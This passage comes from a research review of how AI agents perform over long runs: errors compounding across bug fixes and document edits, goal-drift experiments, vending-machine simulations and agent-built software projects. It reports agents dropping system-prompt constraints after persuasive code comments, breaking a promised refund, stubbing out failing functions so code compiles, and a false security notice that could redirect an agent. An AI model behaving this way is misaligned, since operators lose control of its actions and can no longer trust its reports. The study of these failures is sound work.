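The evidence has two main limits. A chain of three bugs is short, and Jin and colleagues could not build one longer than five. They also acknowledge that some tests check for details that no bug report mentions. An agent may therefore fail a later test because it couldn't have known what the earlier fix needed to include.

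### Continuous development

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used larger units of work. It divided stretches of development in seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent goal such as adding a feature. The developers had changed an average of 27 files per milestone. In the continuous test, the agent works on a single copy of the project, and each milestone becomes available once the agent has submitted the ones it depends on. In the independent test, the agent starts every milestone from the developers' own code.

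Scores on independent milestones were above 80%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score in continuous work at 38%. The difference was largest on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% on independent milestones and 21% in continuous work.

The score for each milestone is the harmonic mean of recall, the share of required new tests that the agent's code passes, and precision, the share of changed test results that are improvements rather than breakages. The score is low if either is low. An agent can earn a fair score without completing the milestone, so these scores are not success rates. In continuous work, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate of fully completed milestones, at only 13%.

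Inserting 80% and 38% into the formula for the horizon residual would therefore be wrong. Peng and colleagues point out that to predict what a continuous run should achieve, one must first combine the independent results along the dependency graph. The 38% is an average over milestones, whereas the product baseline predicts the chance of completing all of them.

A simple example shows how much the missing step could matter. Suppose an agent completes a milestone 80% of the time when everything the milestone depends on is correct, and never otherwise. In a line of nine milestones, each depending on the one before, it would complete 80% of first milestones, 64% of second ones and 13% of ninth ones. The average is 38%, although the agent is as capable at the ninth milestone as at the first. Compounding alone could therefore produce a drop of this size, but the example doesn't explain the actual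 result, because the real milestones do not form a single line and the real scores give partial credit.

For the stronger models, cumulative recall rose in nearly a straight line during the runs, which means the agents kept adding new features at an almost steady rate. Cumulative precision levelled off for every model. Deng and colleagues conclude that the agents could still write new code but did not stop breakages from building up. A single early fault can cause test failures at dozens of later milestones, so precision can suffer even if the agent doesn't make new mistakes more often. In Claude Opus 4.6's runs, inherited failures made up a growing share of all failures.

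Working continuously also helped the agents midway through a run, when they typically needed about 17% fewer turns for a milestone than when given the same milestone on its own, because they already knew the project. This advantage later disappeared as they spent more effort on debugging. Near the end, some agents edited frantically while others gave up early. Agents that kept changing the same files without running tests had the worst scores, although this is only a correlation.

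The benchmark probably overstates how far errors spread in ordinary maintenance, because Deng and colleagues left out changes with no clear dependencies on other code.

### Editing a document twenty times

Inherited work is usually harder to check outside programming. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gets around this by using edits that can be undone. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, on a second instruction, merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original, so the researchers need no answer key for the split files.

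The DELEGATE-52 benchmark covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, subtitles, sheet music and computer code. For each kind, a program breaks the document into its parts and measures how much of the original content has survived. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms does not. The model carries out ten round trips, or 20 edits, each in a new session that inherits only the document from earlier sessions.

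After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. Three of the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had lost about a quarter. The last column of the table shows how much would have survived if every round trip had preserved the same proportion as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 at the initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% | 72% |
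| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 48% | 41% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91% | 64% | 39% |

All five models lost less content than a constant rate of loss would predict. GPT-5.4 lost nearly six percentage points in the first round trip and less than one in the last. This slowdown doesn't show that the model became more careful, because fragile documents suffer most of their damage early and the test repeats the same edits once it runs out of new ones. Still, the result counts against the idea that each error makes the next more likely. The content declines because nobody restores what the model has lost, and a model that has never seen the original can't restore it. When the researchers extended the test to 100 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 59% of the content.

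The averages also don't show how unevenly the damage occurred. Most round trips left the documents almost intact, but losses of ten points or more in a single round trip accounted for at least 80% of the total loss. By the end, 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had suffered at least one such loss, compared with 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones were more likely to keep it but introduce errors, which a reader may find harder to notice.

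Python was the only kind of document that most models could edit repeatedly with little damage. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a kind of document if at least 98% of the content is intact after 20 edits, and 17 of the 19 models met that standard for Python. Models may do better on code because developers can train them on it with automatic checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met the standard for 11 of the 52 kinds of document. Models generally did better on text with a regular structure than on prose such as recipes and fiction.

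The Python result is compatible with the failures in chains of bug fixes because the two tests measure different abilities. A round trip requires a model to preserve what is already there. An agent can do that very well and still write an incomplete bug fix that leaves out things later work will need.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their measure. It cannot identify which of the two edits in a round trip caused an error. A high score doesn't prove that the intermediate version was correct, because a model can make a simplified version of an edit and then easily reverse it. A language model used as a judge rated about one edit in six as only partly attempted, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The test also excludes edits that have no exact reverse, such as improving the style of a text, and users have no chance to point out mistakes. In real work, a person who checked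 the ledger between edits might catch some of the large losses.

### Damage through the context

In the document tests, every edit begins in a new session, so the damage can come only from the work itself. The bug chains allow a more direct comparison, because two of the conditions differ only in whether the agent keeps its old conversation. On average, the dead ends and mistaken ideas in that conversation did no measurable harm beyond what was already in the code, and keeping it made no difference to the results. GPT-5.5's success rate on the third bug, however, rose from 28% to 38% when it could see how it had handled the first two.

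Shortening the context did not help. Jin and colleagues tried one version of the scaffold that summarised the conversation once it passed 50,000 tokens, and another that left viewing and editing files to helper agents. Starting from inherited code instead of correct code reduced success by 40% and 41% with these versions, compared with 33% when the agent kept the full text. The summaries may have dropped details that the agent needed.

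In other experiments, the context alone did harm performance, an effect researchers often call context rot. The document tests normally include several related files that the model doesn't need, adding 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score only from 94.3% to 94.7% after two edits, but from 71.5% to 77.8% after 20. The unneeded files were the same size at every edit, so the gap widened because small extra errors from each session accumulated in the document, not because the context kept growing.

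Results were also worse for larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of 1,000-token documents but only 60% of 10,000-token ones. This comparison is harder to interpret, since a longer document fills more of the context and contains more material to get right.

Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading and writing files and running code. With these tools, the models preserved about six percentage points less of the documents on average than when they rewrote them directly, perhaps partly because they had to process two to five times as much text. But the scaffold was basic, and the difference was only three points for GPT-5.4, so a better scaffold might reverse the result.

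The largest reported effect of context comes from web agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a 2025 preprint in which agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% when the same tasks came within a longer history of interaction. The information the agents needed was still in their context. Most failures involved losing track of the objective or repeating unproductive actions. This result fits the degradation hypothesis much more closely than anything in the bug chains, because the task stays the same and the agents inherit no damaged work. However, the preprint predates the newest models in the 2026 studies, and the surrounding history may have been less relevant than an agent's own notes on a related bug.

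The content of a model's history can matter more than its length. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which models played repeated games where players can cooperate or exploit each other. Replacing the models' visible history with invented records of cooperation of the same length restored much of their cooperation. The effect resembles self-conditioning in the running-total task, and both results suggest that a long but useful history could be harmless.

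### Newer models and persistent sessions

Inherited code still lowers the performance of the newest models tested in the repository studies. GPT-5.5 fixed the third bug 76% of the time when it started from a correct repository, but 28% of the time when it started from its own earlier work in a new conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 72% and 24%. Being better at fixing isolated bugs gave models little protection, since the average relative loss per bug ranged only from 36% to 42% across all seven models.

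Absolute performance has improved quickly, though. In continuous development with the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36%, up from 26% for Claude Opus 4.5. In the document tests, GPT-5.4 preserved 72% of content after 20 edits, compared with 15% for a version of GPT-4o released 16 months earlier. A model that makes fewer errors carries fewer into its later work, even if each error is still as damaging.

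Developers might also train agents directly for long sessions. *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform* (Voss, 2026) describes a study that does this, *No Reset* by Froger and colleagues, which was under review in late 2026. They turned two existing benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of software repairs, into sequences in which files, memory and conversation carry over. Agents were less reliable in these sequences than on separate tasks. Reinforcement learning on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task absent from the training. Voss gives no figures for either effect, so it is unclear whether the training eliminates the drop in reliability or only reduces it.

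Inheriting earlier work can also help. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on the same tasks with and without the state they had kept from earlier tasks. Some of the agents use newer models than those in the repository studies, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All five found good solutions sooner on average when they kept their earlier state. The effect on final solution quality varied by agent and type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained enough to nearly catch up with the stronger models, and several agents gained most on later tasks.

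This is some of the best evidence for the strong version of the threshold hypothesis, in which an agent's work improves as a run proceeds. It applies to tasks with recurring structures, where a method that worked once is likely to work again. An agent working through a chain of bug fixes can similarly learn about the project as it goes, but it must also build on every mistake it has left in the code.

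## Experiments on whether agents keep their goals

An agent may fail at its assigned goal while still pursuing it, or it may work competently towards a different one. For example, an agent managing an investment fund might be told to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the fund owns. If it buys shares in an oil producer because it misread a table of emissions, it is still pursuing the goal but has made a mistake that better data would prevent. If it buys them because a series of emails persuaded it to put profit first, it has stopped pursuing the goal, and better data would not prevent that.

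An agent shows goal drift when it departs from its goal or constraints during a run. Experimenters mostly infer drift from the agent's actions, so their scores can include ordinary mistakes. The agent's goal is more likely to have changed if the errors all favour one competing goal, or if the agent explains the change in its messages. If a clearer instruction removes the problem, the agent may have misunderstood the original one.

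### Trading stocks under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The system prompt, standing instructions that the model sees throughout the run, set a goal such as minimising emissions or maximising profit. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and bought or sold stocks. The researchers divided the stocks into two groups, so that every purchase served one goal and worked against the other.

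The agents then faced pressure towards the competing goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read news about more profitable rivals, or an email with the argument that better returns would help pension funds. No message included a direct instruction to change goals.

The main drift score compares each run with a baseline run that has no such pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1. If it puts a larger share into the right stocks under pressure, the score is zero, so random variation between runs can produce a small positive average even without drift.

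The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. When it only stated the goal, the four models tested scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 with the emissions goal. The more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. Drift nearly disappeared when a stronger prompt instructed the agent to treat its assigned goal as its only goal and ignore the other completely. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a fund manager would normally consider the views of the fund's stakeholders.

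A harder test required the agent to change course by itself. The agent first pursued profit as a temporary means to its real goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice, return to the emissions goal and sell its high-emission stocks. All the agents drifted more after a longer temporary phase, even with the strong prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, and in 240 runs it never scored above zero for buying the wrong stocks. Its only lapse was a slight tendency to keep stocks it should have sold.

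The other agents also tended to do worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, which looks more like failing to finish the task than changing goals. But when Arike and colleagues asked the agents at the end which goal they were following, GPT-4o mini named one that differed from its instructions in a large majority of runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These answers agree with the drift scores, although an agent may infer its "goal" from its own past trades.

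### Length or imitation

To test whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase, in which the agent pursued profit, with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Agents then drifted much less in almost every case.

In another version, the researchers kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose as the context contained more of these strings. The researchers attribute the drift mainly to pattern-matching, the tendency to continue what is in the context. Sinha and colleagues suggested the same tendency as the cause of self-conditioning.

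They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations between the two sets of drift scores were not statistically significant. The drift score is also flawed here, because an agent that copies the random strings makes no valid trades and gets the maximum score without adopting another goal.

The researchers also had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's history than after its own. Claude bought some of the wrong stocks after GPT-4o mini's history, which it had never done after its own. Most of these differences were not significant either, and Claude remained much better than GPT-4o mini in both cases.

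### Newer models and inherited histories

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran the trading simulation with newer models. They changed the score to reflect the state of the fund in each quarter, so an agent that corrects its course can return to a score of zero. If the fund is fully invested, the score is the fraction of it held in the wrong stocks.

Under direct pressure for 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted again, while every newer model showed no drift or almost none. These models had the profit goal and a strong prompt. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten quarters, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. In a similar test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after a 32-quarter temporary phase ended.

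A third test used each model's own history. The agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to set the emissions goal without announcing the change. The table shows whether each model then followed the goal in its system prompt. The last column comes from a simulated emergency room.

| Model | Trading, after a run that drifted | Trading, after a temporary goal | Trading, after a rewritten prompt | Emergency room, after a run that drifted |
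|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 mini | Yes | Not consistently | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Not consistently | Not consistently | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | No | Not consistently | Yes | Yes |
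| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | No | Not fully |

Only GPT-5.1 passed every test. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning had kept to the goal despite 30 quarters of emails and news, but when they took over the drifting run, they generally moved even further from the goal. That test uses a single history from GPT-4o mini, so another history might give different results.

Much of the remaining drift came from agents that had identified the right goal but did only part of the work. After the temporary phase, most models put each quarter's new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told the agent to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. When they left out that explicit requirement, GPT-5 mini no longer recovered fully from the drifting run. A clearer prompt solved the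 problem, so the model seems to have misunderstood how much the task covered.

The rewritten prompt gives better evidence that an agent's history can outweigh an instruction. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept maximising profit even though their system prompt now called for lower emissions. Claude changed course when it could reason first. Written reasoning also reduced the influence of the model's earlier behaviour in the running-total experiment, but the trading results show that it does not always remove that influence.

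How often a model followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request did not predict how well it resisted drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, despite its poor results with inherited histories. The Gemini models usually followed the user, even though they had adapted reliably to the rewritten prompt.

In the emergency-room simulation, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. The agents came under pressure from messages and from patient deaths, since each critical patient had a 20% chance of dying at every step. The score measured how many pairs of patients were in the wrong order. Most newer models kept to the insurance rule, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted noticeably.

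Inherited drift was weaker here than in trading. After GPT-4o mini's drifting run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Sorting also leaves an agent less to undo, because the agent can reorder the whole queue at its next turn. The insurance rule also shows that keeping a goal isn't desirable if the goal itself is bad.

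### Constraints that conflict with a model's values

Coding agents usually have to follow constraints on how they work as well as complete the work. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming requests in a row, in random order, under a constraint in the system prompt. In one case, the constraint required the agent to export user records without anonymizing them. The code contained comments in favor of anonymizing them, ranging from a colleague's suggestion to a notice that auditors had found a serious breach of privacy law. The researchers also tested the reverse, with a constraint that protected privacy and comments in favor of more useful data.

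They did the same with two other conflicts: the convenience of writing passwords into the code against security, and speed against repeated security checks. A program checked the agent's code for telltale signs, such as whether the agent had turned on anonymisation. Each of the three models did ten runs per condition.

GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up constraints that went against privacy or security much more readily than constraints that protected privacy or security. GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction to export full records when there were no comments, but broke it almost every time when there were. In the conflict between speed and security, its violation rate under pressure rose from 0% at the first request to 100% by the ninth. Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke that constraint, but it yielded to pressure in the other two conflicts.

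Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way, exporting personal data after reading arguments in comments that this would improve a machine-learning model. It openly described the choice in its messages to the user, so the export was probably not a coding mistake. A general tendency to become more cautious over time could not explain this result.

Some apparent drift, however, was probably a mistake. GPT-5 mini and Grok increasingly failed to put passwords in the code as instructed, even when no comments contradicted the instruction. A language model that looked for deliberate violations found none in these runs, and Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents had trouble carrying out the instruction.

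The rise over 12 requests is also hard to attribute to length, because the agent meets more comments arguing against the constraint as it goes on. In most of the runs without such comments, violations stayed rare. An agent might reasonably treat a notice about privacy law as newer information about what its employer wants. But anyone who can edit the code can write such a notice, so an attacker could use a false security warning to persuade an agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. The constraints were somewhat contrived, the programs were small, and all three conflicts involved privacy or security, so it is unclear whether agents would also gradually abandon a preference about coding style.

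### Running a vending machine

The trading and coding tests last dozens of steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave agents a much longer job made of simple tasks. The agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. It can see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and most runs consumed about 25 million tokens.

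The score is the agent's final net worth, including unsold goods. The table shows some of the results, from five runs of each model and one run by a person who worked for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

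Claude showed it could do the work in its best run, where it tracked stock and daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends. Yet it sold nothing in its worst run. On average, every model tested stopped making sales before the end of the run.

In its shortest run, Claude treated an order as delivered before it had arrived, so the second agent could not fill the machine. Claude also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual rule was ten days without paying the fee. It sent urgent messages to executives who did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 charges continued. By then it had stopped pursuing its goal because it had wrongly concluded that the business was finished.

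Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up, and concluded that limited memory did not cause them. With only five runs per model, they could have missed a modest effect. Their result is also compatible with self-conditioning, because a false belief and the actions based on it can remain in the context window. The models rarely recovered once they had gone wrong, which corresponds to a very low repair rate in the two-state model.

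The successor test runs for a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final cash balance. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* lists balances of $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later test, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models in that test ran competing machines and could email each other, so the result is not directly comparable with the others.

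Unlike some of the 2025 models, these agents clearly don't collapse early in most runs. But they still earn far less than a strong human strategy would, which the test's developer, Andon Labs, estimates at roughly $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 13% of that figure. We can't tell from the final balance alone whether an agent traded steadily but badly or did well for some months and then got worse.

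In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 pursued its goal of making money so hard that it ignored a limit nobody had spelled out. TechRadar reports that the agent promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters".

A larger simulation suggests that agents are still weak at running a business. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 20 vending machines in different kinds of location to run for 180 simulated days. The machines share one warehouse, deliveries take three days, and each restocking visit costs money. Four of the five agents, which included recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules.

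Shi and colleagues attribute the agents' poor results to attempting infeasible actions, managing stock badly, and failing to use feedback to improve their policies. An agent can make all of these mistakes while still pursuing its goal. The rule-based program has the advantage that it cannot drift, because it applies the same policy on day 180 as on day one, but its lead does not show that the agents drifted.

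### Scattered errors and wrong goals

Researchers can also run an agent on the same task many times and check whether it fails the same way each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use this method to compare two kinds of failure. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should keep producing similar bad results, while a confused model should produce a different result on each attempt.

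They took at least 30 samples per question in most of their tests and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the "error-incoherence":

error-incoherence = variance / error

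The value is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and approaches 1 when the average answer is right but individual answers vary.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, AI safety questions, and software repairs. Error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning a model wrote or the number of actions it took. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so to control for difficulty they also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent but about as accurate.

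They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would matter for long runs, but the measurements don't establish it.

The measure gives little information about a model's goals when the model is usually right. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly in 90% of attempts and picks the same wrong option in the other 10%. On the squared-error version of the measure, bias² is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and the total error is 0.2. Variance therefore makes up 90% of the error, even though every mistake is identical. If the model spread its mistakes evenly over three wrong options, variance would make up 93%. An agent that pursued one harmful goal in a tenth of its runs would therefore look almost as incoherent as one that failed at random equally often.

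RobertM makes a related point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model whose errors are tiny but come almost entirely from variance would count as highly incoherent, even though it could still pursue a goal effectively. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as coherent. RobertM also objects that bias can come from a lack of ability. In one experiment, small models trained to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure had a large bias because they could not follow it well, not because they had the wrong goal.

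The effect of length has other possible explanations. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the available answers than a short one, whichever model writes it. Uncertainty could also cause the length, because a model that is uncertain between answers may write more. If length itself scattered the answers, giving models a larger reasoning budget should have increased error-incoherence. When the researchers did this, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, which supports the second explanation.

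The claim about larger models is even weaker. In the Qwen3 family, bigger models became more consistent on easy questions and showed a noisy trend towards less consistency on the hardest ones. One of the paper's researchers replied to the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The researcher added that the team had not studied whether errors within a single transcript are correlated.

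A study of goal drift would need that measurement. An agent that settled on a random wrong goal at the start of each run, then pursued it for days without changing it, would produce high variance between runs but no drift within any of them. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that their tasks had well-defined targets. They expect consistent errors to make up a larger share of the total error as models improve if training rewards the wrong thing.

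### Which kinds of drift remain

Agents have improved most at resisting direct pressure. In the trading simulation, newer models from four developers ignored messages that made GPT-4o mini drift, though they also had a clearer prompt than the one that produced the worst results in 2025. Complete breakdowns in long simulated jobs also seem to have become less common, judging by how much money the 2026 models made.

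Models can still start to drift after seeing a history in which an agent pursued another goal. This fits one part of the degradation hypothesis, because the same instruction has less effect after some histories than after others. But the content of the history matters far more than its length. A history of thirty quarters often did visible harm when it showed another model drifting, but not when it showed the model's own consistent trading.

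Drift does not always keep growing. GPT-5.1 returned to its goal within ten quarters of taking over a drifting run, and several models recovered quickly in the emergency room test. Other models moved further from their goal in the trading test, and ten quarters is too short to tell whether they would have levelled off. GPT-5 mini's violation rate in the coding test rose until it reached 100%.

Agents can also still drift when their goals conflict with the model's trained values. Small coding models from 2025 gave up some constraints after a few targeted comments, despite a clear instruction in the system prompt.

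In the trading, emergency-room and coding tests, the goal or constraint stayed in the system prompt, where the model could read it at every step. In ordinary use, a person may mention a constraint only once, early in a long conversation. Chen and colleagues note that summarising earlier material carries some risk to correctness. If a summary omits the constraint, the agent can break it even though its goal hasn't changed. None of these experiments measures how often that happens. A tester could test this by putting the same constraint in the system prompt in some runs and in an early message in others, then comparing violations with and without summarising.

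## Evidence from very long projects

In early 2026, people began to report that agents had done software work that would take a person months or years, far longer than most tasks in METR's suite. If agents made errors at a steady rate and could not repair them, almost none of these projects would have succeeded. But the reports are harder to interpret than experiments, because the projects had no control condition and the people in charge often helped the agents.

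### The case that agents can do months of work

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt made an optimistic case in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It covers software engineering (SWE) tasks where the agent can check its results easily and cheaply and needs few ideas that are not already on the internet. He estimated that the best public models on 1 March had a 50% time horizon of between one month and several years on such tasks, if the agent's budget was about what a person would cost. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

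Greenblatt estimated that these horizons were around 20 times as long as those on METR's suite, and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, so a factor of 20 gives six weeks of full-time work and a factor of 100 gives about seven months. He attributed most of the gap to the kind of task rather than to weak scaffolds in METR's tests. But on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies, he thought horizons were a third to half as long as on METR's suite.

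In his own experiments, Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. By these estimates, the agents did at most about a third of the work. One of the resulting programs came close to a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. The other was mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type. Greenblatt spent an hour or two writing instructions, and later had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going. He did not name the projects, so other people cannot check his judgement.

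Greenblatt thinks the agents succeed because they can write tests and then improve the program against them for as long as the budget lasts. An agent that gets confused and makes a bad change will usually see a test fail and can then fix the mistake. Several agents can write tests separately, so that one agent's bad test does less harm. He argues that an agent that always notices and repairs its mistakes has no limit on its horizon, so beyond some point each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the one before.

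Greenblatt's argument is the middle version of the threshold hypothesis, in which later tests expose earlier mistakes. In the two-state model, the horizon becomes unlimited only if irreversible errors disappear, so the argument depends on tests that catch nearly every mistake that matters.

Easy checking also helps developers train models, which could explain the same results. Greenblatt thinks the agent's ability to check its own work matters more. He expects agents to do much better on tasks they can check themselves than on tasks that only the developer can check during training. He thinks the gap between this second group and tasks that are hard for anyone to check is much smaller.

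### Long projects made of short jobs

One reply to Greenblatt is that these projects succeed because they are easy to divide. A very large team of programmers could finish a project that would take one person a year, even if each member stayed for only a few days and learned little about it, as long as they had a set of tests and an existing program to imitate. Each newcomer could pick a failing test, see how the existing program behaves, write the missing part and check that nothing else broke. On this view, an agent that completes the same project has shown a horizon of days, not a year. Such a team would also make many mistakes in anything the tests do not cover and write code that is hard to maintain, so the agent's work should have the same problems.

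Greenblatt accepted that the horizon might be only a few days by this definition. But he pointed out that an agent with a one-week horizon in this sense could do far more than one that can only complete separate week-long tasks. He added that agents may become better than people at working this way, because they can quickly read earlier agents' notes. Both sides agree that the successes are real, but they disagree more about what those successes imply for work that is hard to divide, where the reply gives less reason to expect rapid progress.

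The reply also limits what we can learn about degradation from such projects. If a project consists of thousands of short sessions, each with a fresh context, its success does not show that an agent can work for months without getting worse, because people may have arranged the work so that no agent had to work that long.

### Two documented projects

Two projects have detailed public accounts. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. Sumner and Carlini both work at Anthropic, which makes the models they used.

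| | Bun translation | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size and duration | 535,496 lines of Zig, in 11 days | About 100,000 lines of Rust, in two weeks |
| Existing tests | Bun's own test suite, with over a million checks | Public compiler test suites, and the established compiler GCC for comparison |
| Human role | One engineer planned the work, watched the agents and changed their instructions | One researcher built the tests and the scaffold, and the agents chose their own tasks |
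| Cost | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Known defects | 19 regressions, since fixed | Slow output, a missing component, a buggy assembler and linker |

The Bun translation began with a three-hour discussion in which Sumner and Claude worked out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Sumner tried the procedure on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and another made corrections. About 64 agents worked at a time, most of them running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

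If each translated file had had a 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,448 were right would have been 23%. The agents were much less accurate than that, since none of the code worked after the first pass. Once they had worked out how the parts of the program depended on each other, the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors. When the program could finally run the full test suite, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 failed, and by the end none failed on any of the six platforms. The agents had not skipped or deleted any tests.

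The agents made thousands of errors and then repaired almost all of the ones that the compiler and the tests could detect, so a model in which the first error is final does not fit this project. The repairs are consistent with Greenblatt's mechanism, but we cannot calculate a horizon residual because nobody measured how often the agents completed each stage from a clean start.

Sumner also played a large part in the repairs. At one point, agents undid each other's work by running commands that reset the shared files. When he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. In both cases he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand, and the problem stopped. The project is therefore evidence about agents supervised by an expert who knows the program well. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers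 with that knowledge about a year.

Most of the 19 regressions that the tests missed came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line updated a list inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the released version of a program, so the update no longer ran there, though it still ran in the version that developers test.

Another regression looks more like what the degradation hypothesis would predict. An agent put a temporary value in the code that stores file names and noted in a comment that it would be replaced in a later phase, but it never was. The number of long file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit. But a single forgotten value in half a million lines does not suggest that the agents' work was getting steadily worse.

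Despite these faults, the translated program works well enough for wide use. The software developer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as one would expect if it runs on the new version of Bun.

### Where the compiler project got stuck

The compiler needed more design work than Bun because the agents had no source code to translate. They also had no internet access. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked at once, and whenever one finished a session, the scaffold started a new agent with an empty context, which read the project's notes and picked a task. Carlini counted nearly 2,000 sessions. Even if all 16 agents worked around the clock for two weeks, the average session lasted less than three hours, so the project resembled a large team of short-term workers.

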